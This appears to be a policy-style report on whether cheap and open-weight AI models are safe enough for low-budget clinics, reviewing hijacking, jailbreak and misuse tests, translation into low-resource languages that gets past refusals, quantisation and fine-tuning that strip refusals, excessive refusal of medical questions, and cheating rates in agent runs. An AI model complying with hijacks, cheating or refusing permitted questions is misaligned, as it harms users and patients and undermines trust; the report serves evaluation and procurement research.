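Missing filters partly explain why cheaper models do worse on safety tests. For its safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them, and ran the open-weight models on its own servers with no added protection. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, takes the same approach. This comparison is fair for a clinic that would download a model and install nothing else, but not for a buyer who would get the model through a host with a good filter. It also cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the developer's training.

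The agent software around a model can also change its safety results. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two agent programs, and the hijacking rate was 46.7% in one and 35.6% in the other. For misuse, the rates were 58.8% and 38.6%. A developer's choice of agent software may therefore make a cheap model considerably safer or less safe.

Size and age also matter. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a statistical model to predict the violation rates of 45 open-weight models from their size and release date. The violation rate was about 10 percentage points lower for a model one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, and about 13 points lower for a model one standard deviation newer. After allowing for both, they found almost no remaining difference between model families, although they compared only four.

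Tight budgets probably lead to less safe models mainly because they limit model size. A clinic that runs a model on a laptop has to choose a small one, and small models had higher violation rates. A clinic that never updates its download also misses any improvements in newer releases. But the statistical model covered only open-weight models, so it does not show how much of the gap between open and closed models comes from size and age. Closed models had lower violation rates than open ones throughout the release dates studied, but their developers rarely disclose their sizes, so outsiders cannot reliably separate out the effect of size.

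Newer models aren't always safer, either. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 in 31.4% of cases and against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro in 50.0%, a difference well outside the margin of error. Attacks on Grok succeeded less often against the newer version, falling from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7. Both Grok models are closed and come from the same company, so differences in openness or ownership can't explain the improvement.

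The remaining factor is the effort developers put into safety, which outsiders can only infer. Arena's twelvefold spread among open-weight models suggests that this effort varies widely, and that a developer can release a model's weights and still train it to usually refuse. Disclosure is a rough sign of effort. Z.AI published coding results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI noted that the company had reported no results on safeguards or agent security benchmarks. Without CAISI's evaluation, buyers would have had far less information about the model's safety.

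For downloaded models, CAISI treats its misuse results as a lower bound because users can remove the models' refusals. This matters to a government worried about criminals, but a clinic's risk from hijacking and mistakes depends on how the model behaves as installed.

### Does price predict safety?

The table lists prices and safety results for six current models. The hijacking figures all come from PromptArmor, so they are comparable. The results in the last column come from different tests and are comparable only where the same test appears twice. The token prices are the list prices that Franzen and CAISI reported. The price shown for DeepSeek V4 Flash is that of its successor, V4.1 Flash.

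| Model | Licence | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Second safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | 10.0% | Cheated in 4.1% of runs (Gray Swan) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 / $20 | No result | Cheated in 4.1% of runs (Gray Swan) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | $1.74 / $3.48, or free to download | 51.4% | Carried out 59.6% of misuse tasks (Chen and colleagues) |
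| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | $0.15 / $0.60, or free to download | 49.5% | No result |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Free to download | 50.0% | Complied in 8.4% of runs (Arena) |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open-weight | Free to download | 30.0% | Complied in 3.6% of runs (Arena) |

The most expensive model has the lowest hijacking rate, so price seems to predict safety results somewhat across companies, but it predicts very little within a company. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 and cheated equally often. DeepSeek's Flash model costs a small fraction of what its Pro model does, and PromptArmor found no clear difference between their hijacking rates, each of which had a margin of error of about 7 points. A buyer who has already chosen DeepSeek would gain no measurable resistance to hijacking by paying for Pro.

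The pattern across companies is also weaker than the table suggests, because the table leaves out closed models that did badly, such as Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed frontier models, were each broken for under $300, while those of two other closed frontier models held. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo, a paid closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a hijacking contest with 13 frontier models and more than 272,000 attacks, in which every model was hijacked at least once.

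A model's developer predicts its safety test results better than its price does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models do well on nearly every test here, while DeepSeek's do badly on hijacking and misuse. Google's newest models are among the hardest to hijack, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate that Faisal reports, so a developer's reputation can't replace test results for the particular model and job.

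Free models differ enough in their test results that a buyer who can't pay for tokens has reason to compare them. In PromptArmor's test, Inkling 2 Small was hijacked in 30.0% of attacks, compared with 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its compliance rate in Arena's test was less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. But an agent with a 30.0% hijacking rate still shouldn't have unsupervised access to patient records.

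### Who runs the tests

CAISI evaluates Chinese frontier models under a political mandate, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and its tasks include looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in what the government calls adversary AI. It keeps its hijacking and safeguard benchmarks private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. But CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, a result that a purely political exercise would probably not have published. The mandate probably influences which models CAISI examines more than the numbers it reports.

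The private evaluators have commercial interests. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. PromptArmor advertises how often its attacks beat frontier models, so it benefits when models look easy to hijack, though this gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. Some of Chen's colleagues work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models.

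Developers also take part in the research directly. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the hijacking contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with staff of CAISI and its British counterpart. This cooperation gives researchers access and expertise they would otherwise lack. It also gives large American developers a say in how the field measures hijacking, while no Chinese developer has staff on the author list.

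These objections do little to weaken the evidence of DeepSeek's poor results. A US government body, a mostly academic group and a security company all found its models easy to misuse or hijack, using different attacks on different versions. The evidence for a general gap between open and closed models is weaker, because usually only the closed models had their filters on.

The choice of which models to test may be a bigger problem for poorer buyers than bias. CAISI, Gray Swan and PromptArmor concentrate on frontier models or the strongest Chinese ones, most of which are far too large for a clinic to run. Nakao and Takemoto included models from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, some of which would fit on a phone or an old laptop. The smaller models in their study tended to have higher violation rates.

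## Do safeguards hold in the languages and settings where cheap models are used?

Researchers test the safety of language models mostly in English, but a farmer in Uganda or a patient in Lagos may write in Luganda, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. On one widely used test, the strongest models now behave about as safely in several other languages as they do in English. Some smaller and cheaper models do not, and others look safe in a language only because they can barely process it. Much less evidence comes from real clinics than from tests.

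### Translating a harmful request

A low-resource language has little digital text for developers to train models on. In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Developers mainly use English examples to teach models to refuse. A model could understand a translated request well enough to answer it but fail to connect it with the requests it had learned to refuse.

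The safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has since shrunk. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, of which Bengali, Swahili and Javanese count as low-resource. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran it on 13 newer models and found that 24.5% of answers in the low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

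Three models account for that whole difference. Unsafe answers were more common in low-resource languages by 17.4 percentage points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 points for LG's EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, and 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3. The gap averaged about zero across the other ten models. It was within one point for the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lee and colleagues say the same of Google's, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

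The results are mixed for buyers of cheap models. The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 were all as safe or slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The two models with the largest gaps are small enough to run on a laptop, but so is Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had a gap of only 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) also found a gap for Llama 3.1 8B, in a smaller test. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 when the same requests were put in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did both the translating and the grading, so the rate for any one language is unreliable. The whole test took two hours on an ordinary computer, so almost any buyer could run a rough check.

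Swahili is the only African language in MultiJail, and it has much more text available than most African languages. One large collection of web text contains 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 239 of Yoruba, 25 of Twi and 5 of Wolof. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in Swahili may therefore refuse them less reliably in Wolof.

English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations (models at particular settings) and collected 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek they tested. Without step-by-step reasoning, Grok models gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding explained little of this difference, since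 it appeared in only 2.2% of the Grok answers they checked.

The two studies used the same requests but reported very different rates of harmful answers. Outside the Grok family, no configuration in Zhang and colleagues' study gave unsafe answers more than 11.8% of the time, about half the average that Lee and colleagues reported. Differences in grading and in the models probably each explain part of the gap, so comparing languages within one study is more reliable than comparing rates between studies.

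Switching from English to Hausa can make answers less safe or safer, depending on the model. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, had native speakers write requests about Nigerian problems such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. GPT-5.1 answered safely 45% of the time in English and 31% in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% in English to 45% in Hausa, so a buyer couldn't have predicted either model's Hausa score from its English score.

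The best evidence on a cheap model from a leading American developer comes from *TukaBench*, a test in seven African languages by Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of requests in English and 32.6% in African languages. For OpenAI's larger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 5.8% to 9.3%. The increase in percentage points was about five times as large for the small model. Models also refused least often when requests mentioned local places and institutions, so a test that only translates American examples will probably make them look safer than they are.

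### When a safe score means the model did not understand

A model can avoid giving a harmful answer by recognising a dangerous request and declining it, or by repeating the question, changing the subject or producing nonsense. In a test that counts only harmful answers, all of these look equally safe.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 harmful requests in English, more than half of them about situations specific to Nigeria, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave the requests to six models. Native speakers judged a sample of the answers for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the request.

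The Chinese open-weight model Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 13% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones. The lower Yoruba rate seems to reflect poor comprehension rather than better safeguards, since the model understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests and refused only 1%. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of requests and gave harmful answers to 28%.

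Developers who fine-tune open-weight models in local languages could make them less safe. Improving Qwen3's Yoruba would make it more useful, but the model could also start giving fluent, harmful advice where it now produces harmless nonsense.

Poor comprehension doesn't guarantee safety, though. Llama 3.3 70B understood 31% of the Yoruba requests, refused none, and gave harmful answers to 31%, up from 16% in English. OpenAI's small closed model GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba, while its refusals fell from 47% to 1%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, another relatively cheap closed model, understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to only 6%, so a cheap model can understand a language and still refuse requests in it.

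Each of these figures comes from about 120 answers, so small differences mean little. The comprehension scores are less reliable than the harm scores. Annotators recorded GPT-4o mini as understanding only 50% of the English requests, a lower share than in Yoruba, probably because they counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. GPT-4o mini's 23-point rise in harm score is unlikely to be due to chance.

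Akinode and colleagues sort answers into harmful, refused and deflected, where a deflected answer misses the point of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no harmful answers in any language, but it deflected 22% of the time in English and 44% in African languages. Open-weight models had considerably more trouble understanding requests than closed ones.

AfriGuard, a dataset by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), covers English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and isiZulu. Each scenario includes both harmful and harmless requests. In one Swahili pair, the harmless request is for help registering a charity in Goma, and the harmful one is for help writing a fake appeal for refugees there. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the answers on how well they handled the risk and on language quality.

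| Model | Safety score, English | Safety score, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (open-weight) | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 66.9 | 47.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (open-weight) | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
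| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

Gemma 4 E4B scores 36 points below Gemini 3.6 Flash in African languages but only about six points below it in English, so a buyer judging by English scores alone might reasonably choose the free model. Incoherent responses get no credit for being harmless, which partly explains why models with poor language scores also have poor safety scores. GPT-5.6 Luna may benefit from being scored by a judge from its own model family, but three human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

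The Qwen-based version of Sunflower, the Ugandan farming model, identified which of ten kinds of harm a request involved about as well in African languages as in English. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 55% and 58%, about the same as those of the best closed models. These results are encouraging, but Azime and colleagues did not include Sunflower in their comparison of models' answers, and a model can recognise a request as fraud and still help with it. AfriGuard also doesn't cover Luganda or most of the other languages in which Sunflower advises farmers.

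### Filters and fine-tuning in local languages

A buyer could put a guard model in front of a cheap model, but guard models also have trouble with some languages. On the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe requests, nearly half of the guard models that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53% or lower. Meta's Llama Guard tended to miss harmful requests in African languages, while several others flagged harmless ones. A host's advertised filter may therefore give much less protection in Hausa than in English.

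Training on local data helps. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter filter this way, and it performed about as well as guard models up to 30 times its size. It can run on modest hardware, which solves part of the cost problem for a clinic.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen, already adapted to African languages, on examples of good answers and refusals. Its safety score in African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9. The score fell to 38.5 for a second version, which was trained on the same dataset but learned to label each request before answering. The first version also got worse at cultural understanding, so a developer would need to check more than the safety score.

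### What excessive refusal costs

Refusing a medical question can also do harm. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler needs an answer, even though the question resembles one about poisoning. If the model refuses in Thai but answers in English, Thai speakers get a worse product.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much usefulness models lose through safety training. They compared four open-weight models with altered versions whose ability to refuse they had largely removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. The more often the altered version won, the more usefulness the original had lost through safety training. Comparing two versions of the same model helps separate this loss from the model's general weakness in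 a language.

The safeguards mostly had greater drawbacks outside English, and in many cases they also gave speakers of other languages less protection from harmful answers. Qwen3's safeguards had only minor drawbacks in some languages, but this was because they often failed to activate there.

Refusals explained most of the drop in performance on the hardest questions. On easier ones, the model usually answered but left out practical steps or covered less of the subject, which a count of refusals would miss. Yoon and colleagues tested Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, so their results don't show how large the problem is in any African language. They also did not test small models, which follow instructions less reliably outside English.

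### What happened in Nairobi's clinics

Researchers wrote the requests in the tests above, and most were deliberately harmful. A clinic also needs to know what happens when its own staff use a model while treating ordinary patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

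Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning the clinician has to read before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records from some of those visits for mistakes.

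Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, and the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda chose that model for its reasoning and speed, so the results are not evidence about the cheapest models. Penda also had advantages that a clinic installing a free chatbot would lack. It had kept electronic records since 2017, put Kenyan guidelines into the tool's instructions and spent months adjusting the warnings. The benefit grew once managers actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool.

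AI Consult relies on written instructions to a general model rather than on fine-tuning, so Penda could replace GPT-4o with a cheaper model without rebuilding the tool. Running the tool on the two models in different clinics would show how many extra errors the cheaper one causes. The Nairobi study didn't make that comparison. Neither it nor the language tests link choosing a model by price to measured harm in patients, so the argument that cheap models hurt patients is still an inference from test results.

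### Who would notice the harm?

Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm. This is reassuring, but the reports would miss any harm that nobody noticed or connected with the advice. Before the study, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool. The team found no harmful advice in 99 of them and could not judge the other because it lacked enough notes.

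An audit of 99 answers can reliably detect only fairly common problems. If 5% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be 0.95⁹⁹, or less than 1%. If 2% were harmful, the chance would be 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. The audit is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 5%, but much weaker evidence against 2%. A clinic without a quality team would have no audit.

Public incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, as Gaikwad points out, and tend to miss harm to marginalised or remote groups. If a chatbot suggests a wrong dose in Hausa, the error will probably reach a database only if a journalist writes about it, most likely in English. A lack of recorded incidents in a language is therefore poor evidence that its speakers are safe.

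### Is a cheap model better than no AI?

A cheap model can be worse than an expensive one and still do more good, because the same budget reaches more people. Suppose a health service with $10,000 can buy either 100,000 answers from an expensive model, of which 2% are harmful, or 1,000,000 answers from a cheap one, of which 5% are harmful. These numbers are invented, and the example treats every other answer as good.

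If, compared with having no AI, a good answer does 1 unit of good and a harmful answer does *h* units of harm, the expensive model's net benefit is 98,000 − 2,000*h* and the cheap model's is 950,000 − 50,000*h*. The cheap model has the greater net benefit if 852,000 is greater than 48,000*h*, so *h* must be below 17.75.

| Cost of a harmful answer (*h*) | Net benefit, expensive model | Net benefit, cheap model |
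|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88,000 | 700,000 |
| 17.75 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 30 | 38,000 | −550,000 |
| 60 | −22,000 | −2,050,000 |

For appointment reminders, a harmful answer may cause little worse than a missed visit, so the cheap model is clearly the better choice. For drug doses, one harmful answer could outweigh hundreds of good ones, and both models would then be worse than no AI unless somebody checked their answers. The cheap model becomes worse than no AI once *h*, the number of good answers that one harmful answer outweighs, passes 19, and the expensive model does once *h* passes 49.

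The cheap model's advantage depends on there being a million useful questions to answer. If the service receives only 100,000, the expensive model gives better answers to all of them, and the cheap model's only advantage is that it saves $9,000. Spending that $9,000 on the expensive model would turn 3,000 harmful answers into good ones, at $3 each. That is good value for questions about drug doses but may not be worth it for reminders. A clinic with 50 consultations a day is in this position because it can't use a million answers.

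Later answers may also be worth less than earlier ones if people ask their most important questions first. If every good answer after the first 100,000 questions is worth half as much, the break-even value of *h* falls from about 18 to about 9. The break-even value also falls from about 18 to about 8 if the cheap model's rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 10% in the local language and the expensive model's rate stays at 2%.

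Human checking, by contrast, favors the cheap model. If clinicians catch 80% of the harmful answers from either model, the cheap model remains the better choice until *h* reaches about 89. But reading its million answers at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,300 hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost $25,000, two and a half times the whole budget for the model. Checking the expensive model's 100,000 answers would cost $2,500.

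Zero is also only a rough estimate of the value of having no AI, because people without it still get advice from nurses, relatives and drug sellers. An AI answer helps more when it replaces a guess than when it repeats what the nurse already knew. Clinics can also improve care without a language model. Penda's earlier system used fixed rules to remind clinicians about common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90% within a year of the system's introduction, alongside other quality work. A clinic that can't afford a safe model may do better to start with reminders like these.

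The calculation also assumes that benefits and harms fall on the same people. A patient who gets unnecessary antibiotics on a model's advice bears some of the harm, but drug-resistant infections can spread to people who never used the model. If users bear only half the harm from each harmful answer, they will prefer the cheap model until *h* reaches 35.5, twice the value at which the model stops being the better choice for the population as a whole. A health ministry buying for that population should count all the harm, even if its patients and clinics would not.

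Fraud victims didn't choose the model either, but a clinic can do little to protect them by buying a more expensive one, because fraudsters can still download the cheap one.

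## Is the model a user receives the one that was tested?

A safety test covers one copy of a model, running with particular settings. Before the model reaches a clinic, somebody may have compressed it, a local firm may have fine-tuned it, and a host may have chosen its settings and instructions. The host may also have switched to a newer version without telling anyone, and a reseller may be supplying a cheaper model under the same name. The measured effects of these changes on safety range from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals.

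CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 covers only one configuration. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai. It used a copy quantised to 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI did not test Z.ai's service or any other host's, and warned that those might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. To check that quantisation had not damaged the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science and mathematics questions. This is good evidence that the copy was about as capable as the original, but it doesn't show that the copy refuses the same requests.

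### Compression

A 4-bit copy of a model rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which makes the file about a quarter of its original size. People who make these copies usually check only that the model is still capable. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this check is enough, using 51 combinations of model and format made from six small models. Of 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, seven refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the originals, although the general quality of their answers held steady or improved. Copies in another format, GGUF, did much better, with refusal rates changing by less than 3 points at the milder compression levels (Q4_K_M and above).

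Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. One copy complied with jailbreaks about ten percentage points less often but also refused more harmless requests. Another produced harmful answers more often in one of the two settings tested, and the third showed no significant change. Copies in the Q4_K_M format again showed no clear change. Two copies with the same number of bits could behave differently, so a buyer can't judge a copy by its bit count.

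Losses can be larger outside English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) measures the share of safe answers to harmful requests. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) measures accuracy on ten-option exam questions. The table shows some of their results for 4-bit copies.

| Model | Measure | English, original → copy | Other language, original → copy |
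|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers | 83.3% → 78.7% | Arabic: 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safe answers | 87.1% → 87.0% | Arabic: 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Correct answers | 65.5% → 61.2% | Swahili: 49.2% → 42.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Correct answers | 66.0% → 66.2% | Swahili: 29.9% → 23.0% |

A buyer who checked either Qwen copy only in English would have found nothing wrong. The Llama result may be due to one badly made copy, since its score on multiple-choice safety questions also fell, from 77% to 35%. Some of the answers that were no longer safe may have been nonsense rather than harmful advice.

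Models converted with either of two 8-bit methods scored within 4 points of the originals in English, Korean and Arabic. So CAISI's 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 is probably close to the original, although GLM-5.2 is far larger than the models in these studies.

Al Hakim and colleagues also protected safety during compression by keeping the weights that matter most to it at full precision. This raised Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic to 89%, well above the uncompressed model's. But they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 11 gigabytes instead of 4, so a clinic with an old laptop loses much of the benefit of compression.

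### Fine-tuning on local data

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its medical accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

For a clinic, lost refusals may matter less than worse medical judgement. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts, which did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information, prioritising correctly and treating demographic groups equally. Larger models can get worse too. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, medical fine-tuning lowered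 the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter one from 6.40 to 4.85.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters for health care, law and finance. Among the models that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and 10.3 at most. One model at first looked several times worse than it was, because the scoring software searched for typical refusal phrases with straight apostrophes while the model wrote curly ones, so many of its refusals were counted as compliance.

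Adding safety examples to the training data doesn't reliably help. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average in Paramkusham's study, but Azime and colleagues' examples in African languages made their model considerably safer. Nakao and Takemoto found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while three other families were less safe.

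The content of the training data seems to matter more than the training process. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models trained on their own answers lost much less safety than models trained on new material. But a firm that wants to improve a model's Luganda has to use new material. It can then merge the adapted model with the original, which helps preserve behaviour learned in English. *BYOL* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, says this is unlikely to guarantee safety in the new language.

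### Hosts' settings and silent updates

Two hosts can run identical weights and still give different answers. One reason is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host or customer places before every conversation. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without the short system prompt about answer format that Z.ai recommends.

Hosts also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

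Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints that its models scored badly on other companies' services. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong settings, but also reports widespread differences between hosts that were harder to explain. One possible cause is an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages in the format a model learned during training. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates because older templates can cause errors when the model uses tools. A host with an old template could therefore provide a worse product even if it has the right weights.

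A host can also replace a model with a newer version under the same name. Few studies have measured how such silent updates affect safety, but differences between named versions show how much safety could change. In PromptArmor's test, for example, attackers hijacked Kimi K3.1 Pro considerably more often than the older Kimi K3. Customers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, where the seller offers one.

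### Resellers that supply another model

Some resellers sell unofficial access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell. Their customers may therefore be people who find official services too expensive or can't pay for them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed before the researchers finished writing.

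The researchers audited three popular services using fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed. One service's GPT-4o mini, for instance, answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score almost the same on difficult science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), so a customer could easily miss the swap, but on competition mathematics they score 14.4% and 3.3%.

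The worst medical result came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of medical licensing exam questions through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A buyer therefore needs to check a model's performance as well as its identity.

The resellers' models scored as less safe than the official versions in some cases and safer in others. On some jailbreaks, one reseller's GPT-5 mini had twice the official version's harmfulness score, though both scores were very low. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were less harmful than the official one, but this may only mean that they were worse at answering. The researchers chose the three services for their popularity, so the results are weak evidence about the other 14 and weaker evidence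 about ordinary hosts.

### Checking files and repeating benchmarks

A buyer who downloads weights can check them with a file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change. When the hash matches the one published with a safety test, the buyer has the tested file. The check is free, but it doesn't cover the chat template unless that file has its own hash, and it can't verify the host's settings. A compressed copy never matches the original's hash, so somebody has to test each copy and publish its hash.

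People who buy from a host never see the model's files, but they can repeat a benchmark and compare the scores. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a tool, adapted from one by Moonshot, that sends a fixed set of prompts to a host. It checks whether the model calls tools on the same prompts as it does on Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls are correctly formed. In results from November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counted 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 on the American host Fireworks. All of Fireworks' calls were correctly formed, so checking only their format would have missed that there were 13% fewer of them.

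Moonshot's newer tool has six checks, covering settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers because damage from quantisation can go unnoticed in short ones. Running all six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too much for a clinic but manageable for a testing organisation. None of the checks measures safety. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so buyers would have more reason to trust the results if an independent tester repeated the checks.

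### Comparing outputs statistically

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a check that doesn't need questions with correct answers. The test collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a host, and the same number from a reference copy of the model. It counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. If answers from one source match each other more than they match answers from the other, by more than chance would explain, the host is probably serving something other than the reference model.

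In simulations with known changes, the test typically detected quantisation or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the team did not share the research with any tested company before publication.

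A difference in outputs isn't necessarily harmful or dishonest. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests can mistake a host's new system prompt or temperature for a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to reduce false accusations by comparing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. It detected swaps in all 630 pairs of models tested, but *CertClaim* notes that a new system prompt could change tool choices too.

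A host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with a sample of 200, other tests that allow for legitimate changes in settings could not detect a host doing this with 10% of requests. API-TAIL instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. A substitute model produces a few such answers, while a change of settings tends to shift all the answers together.

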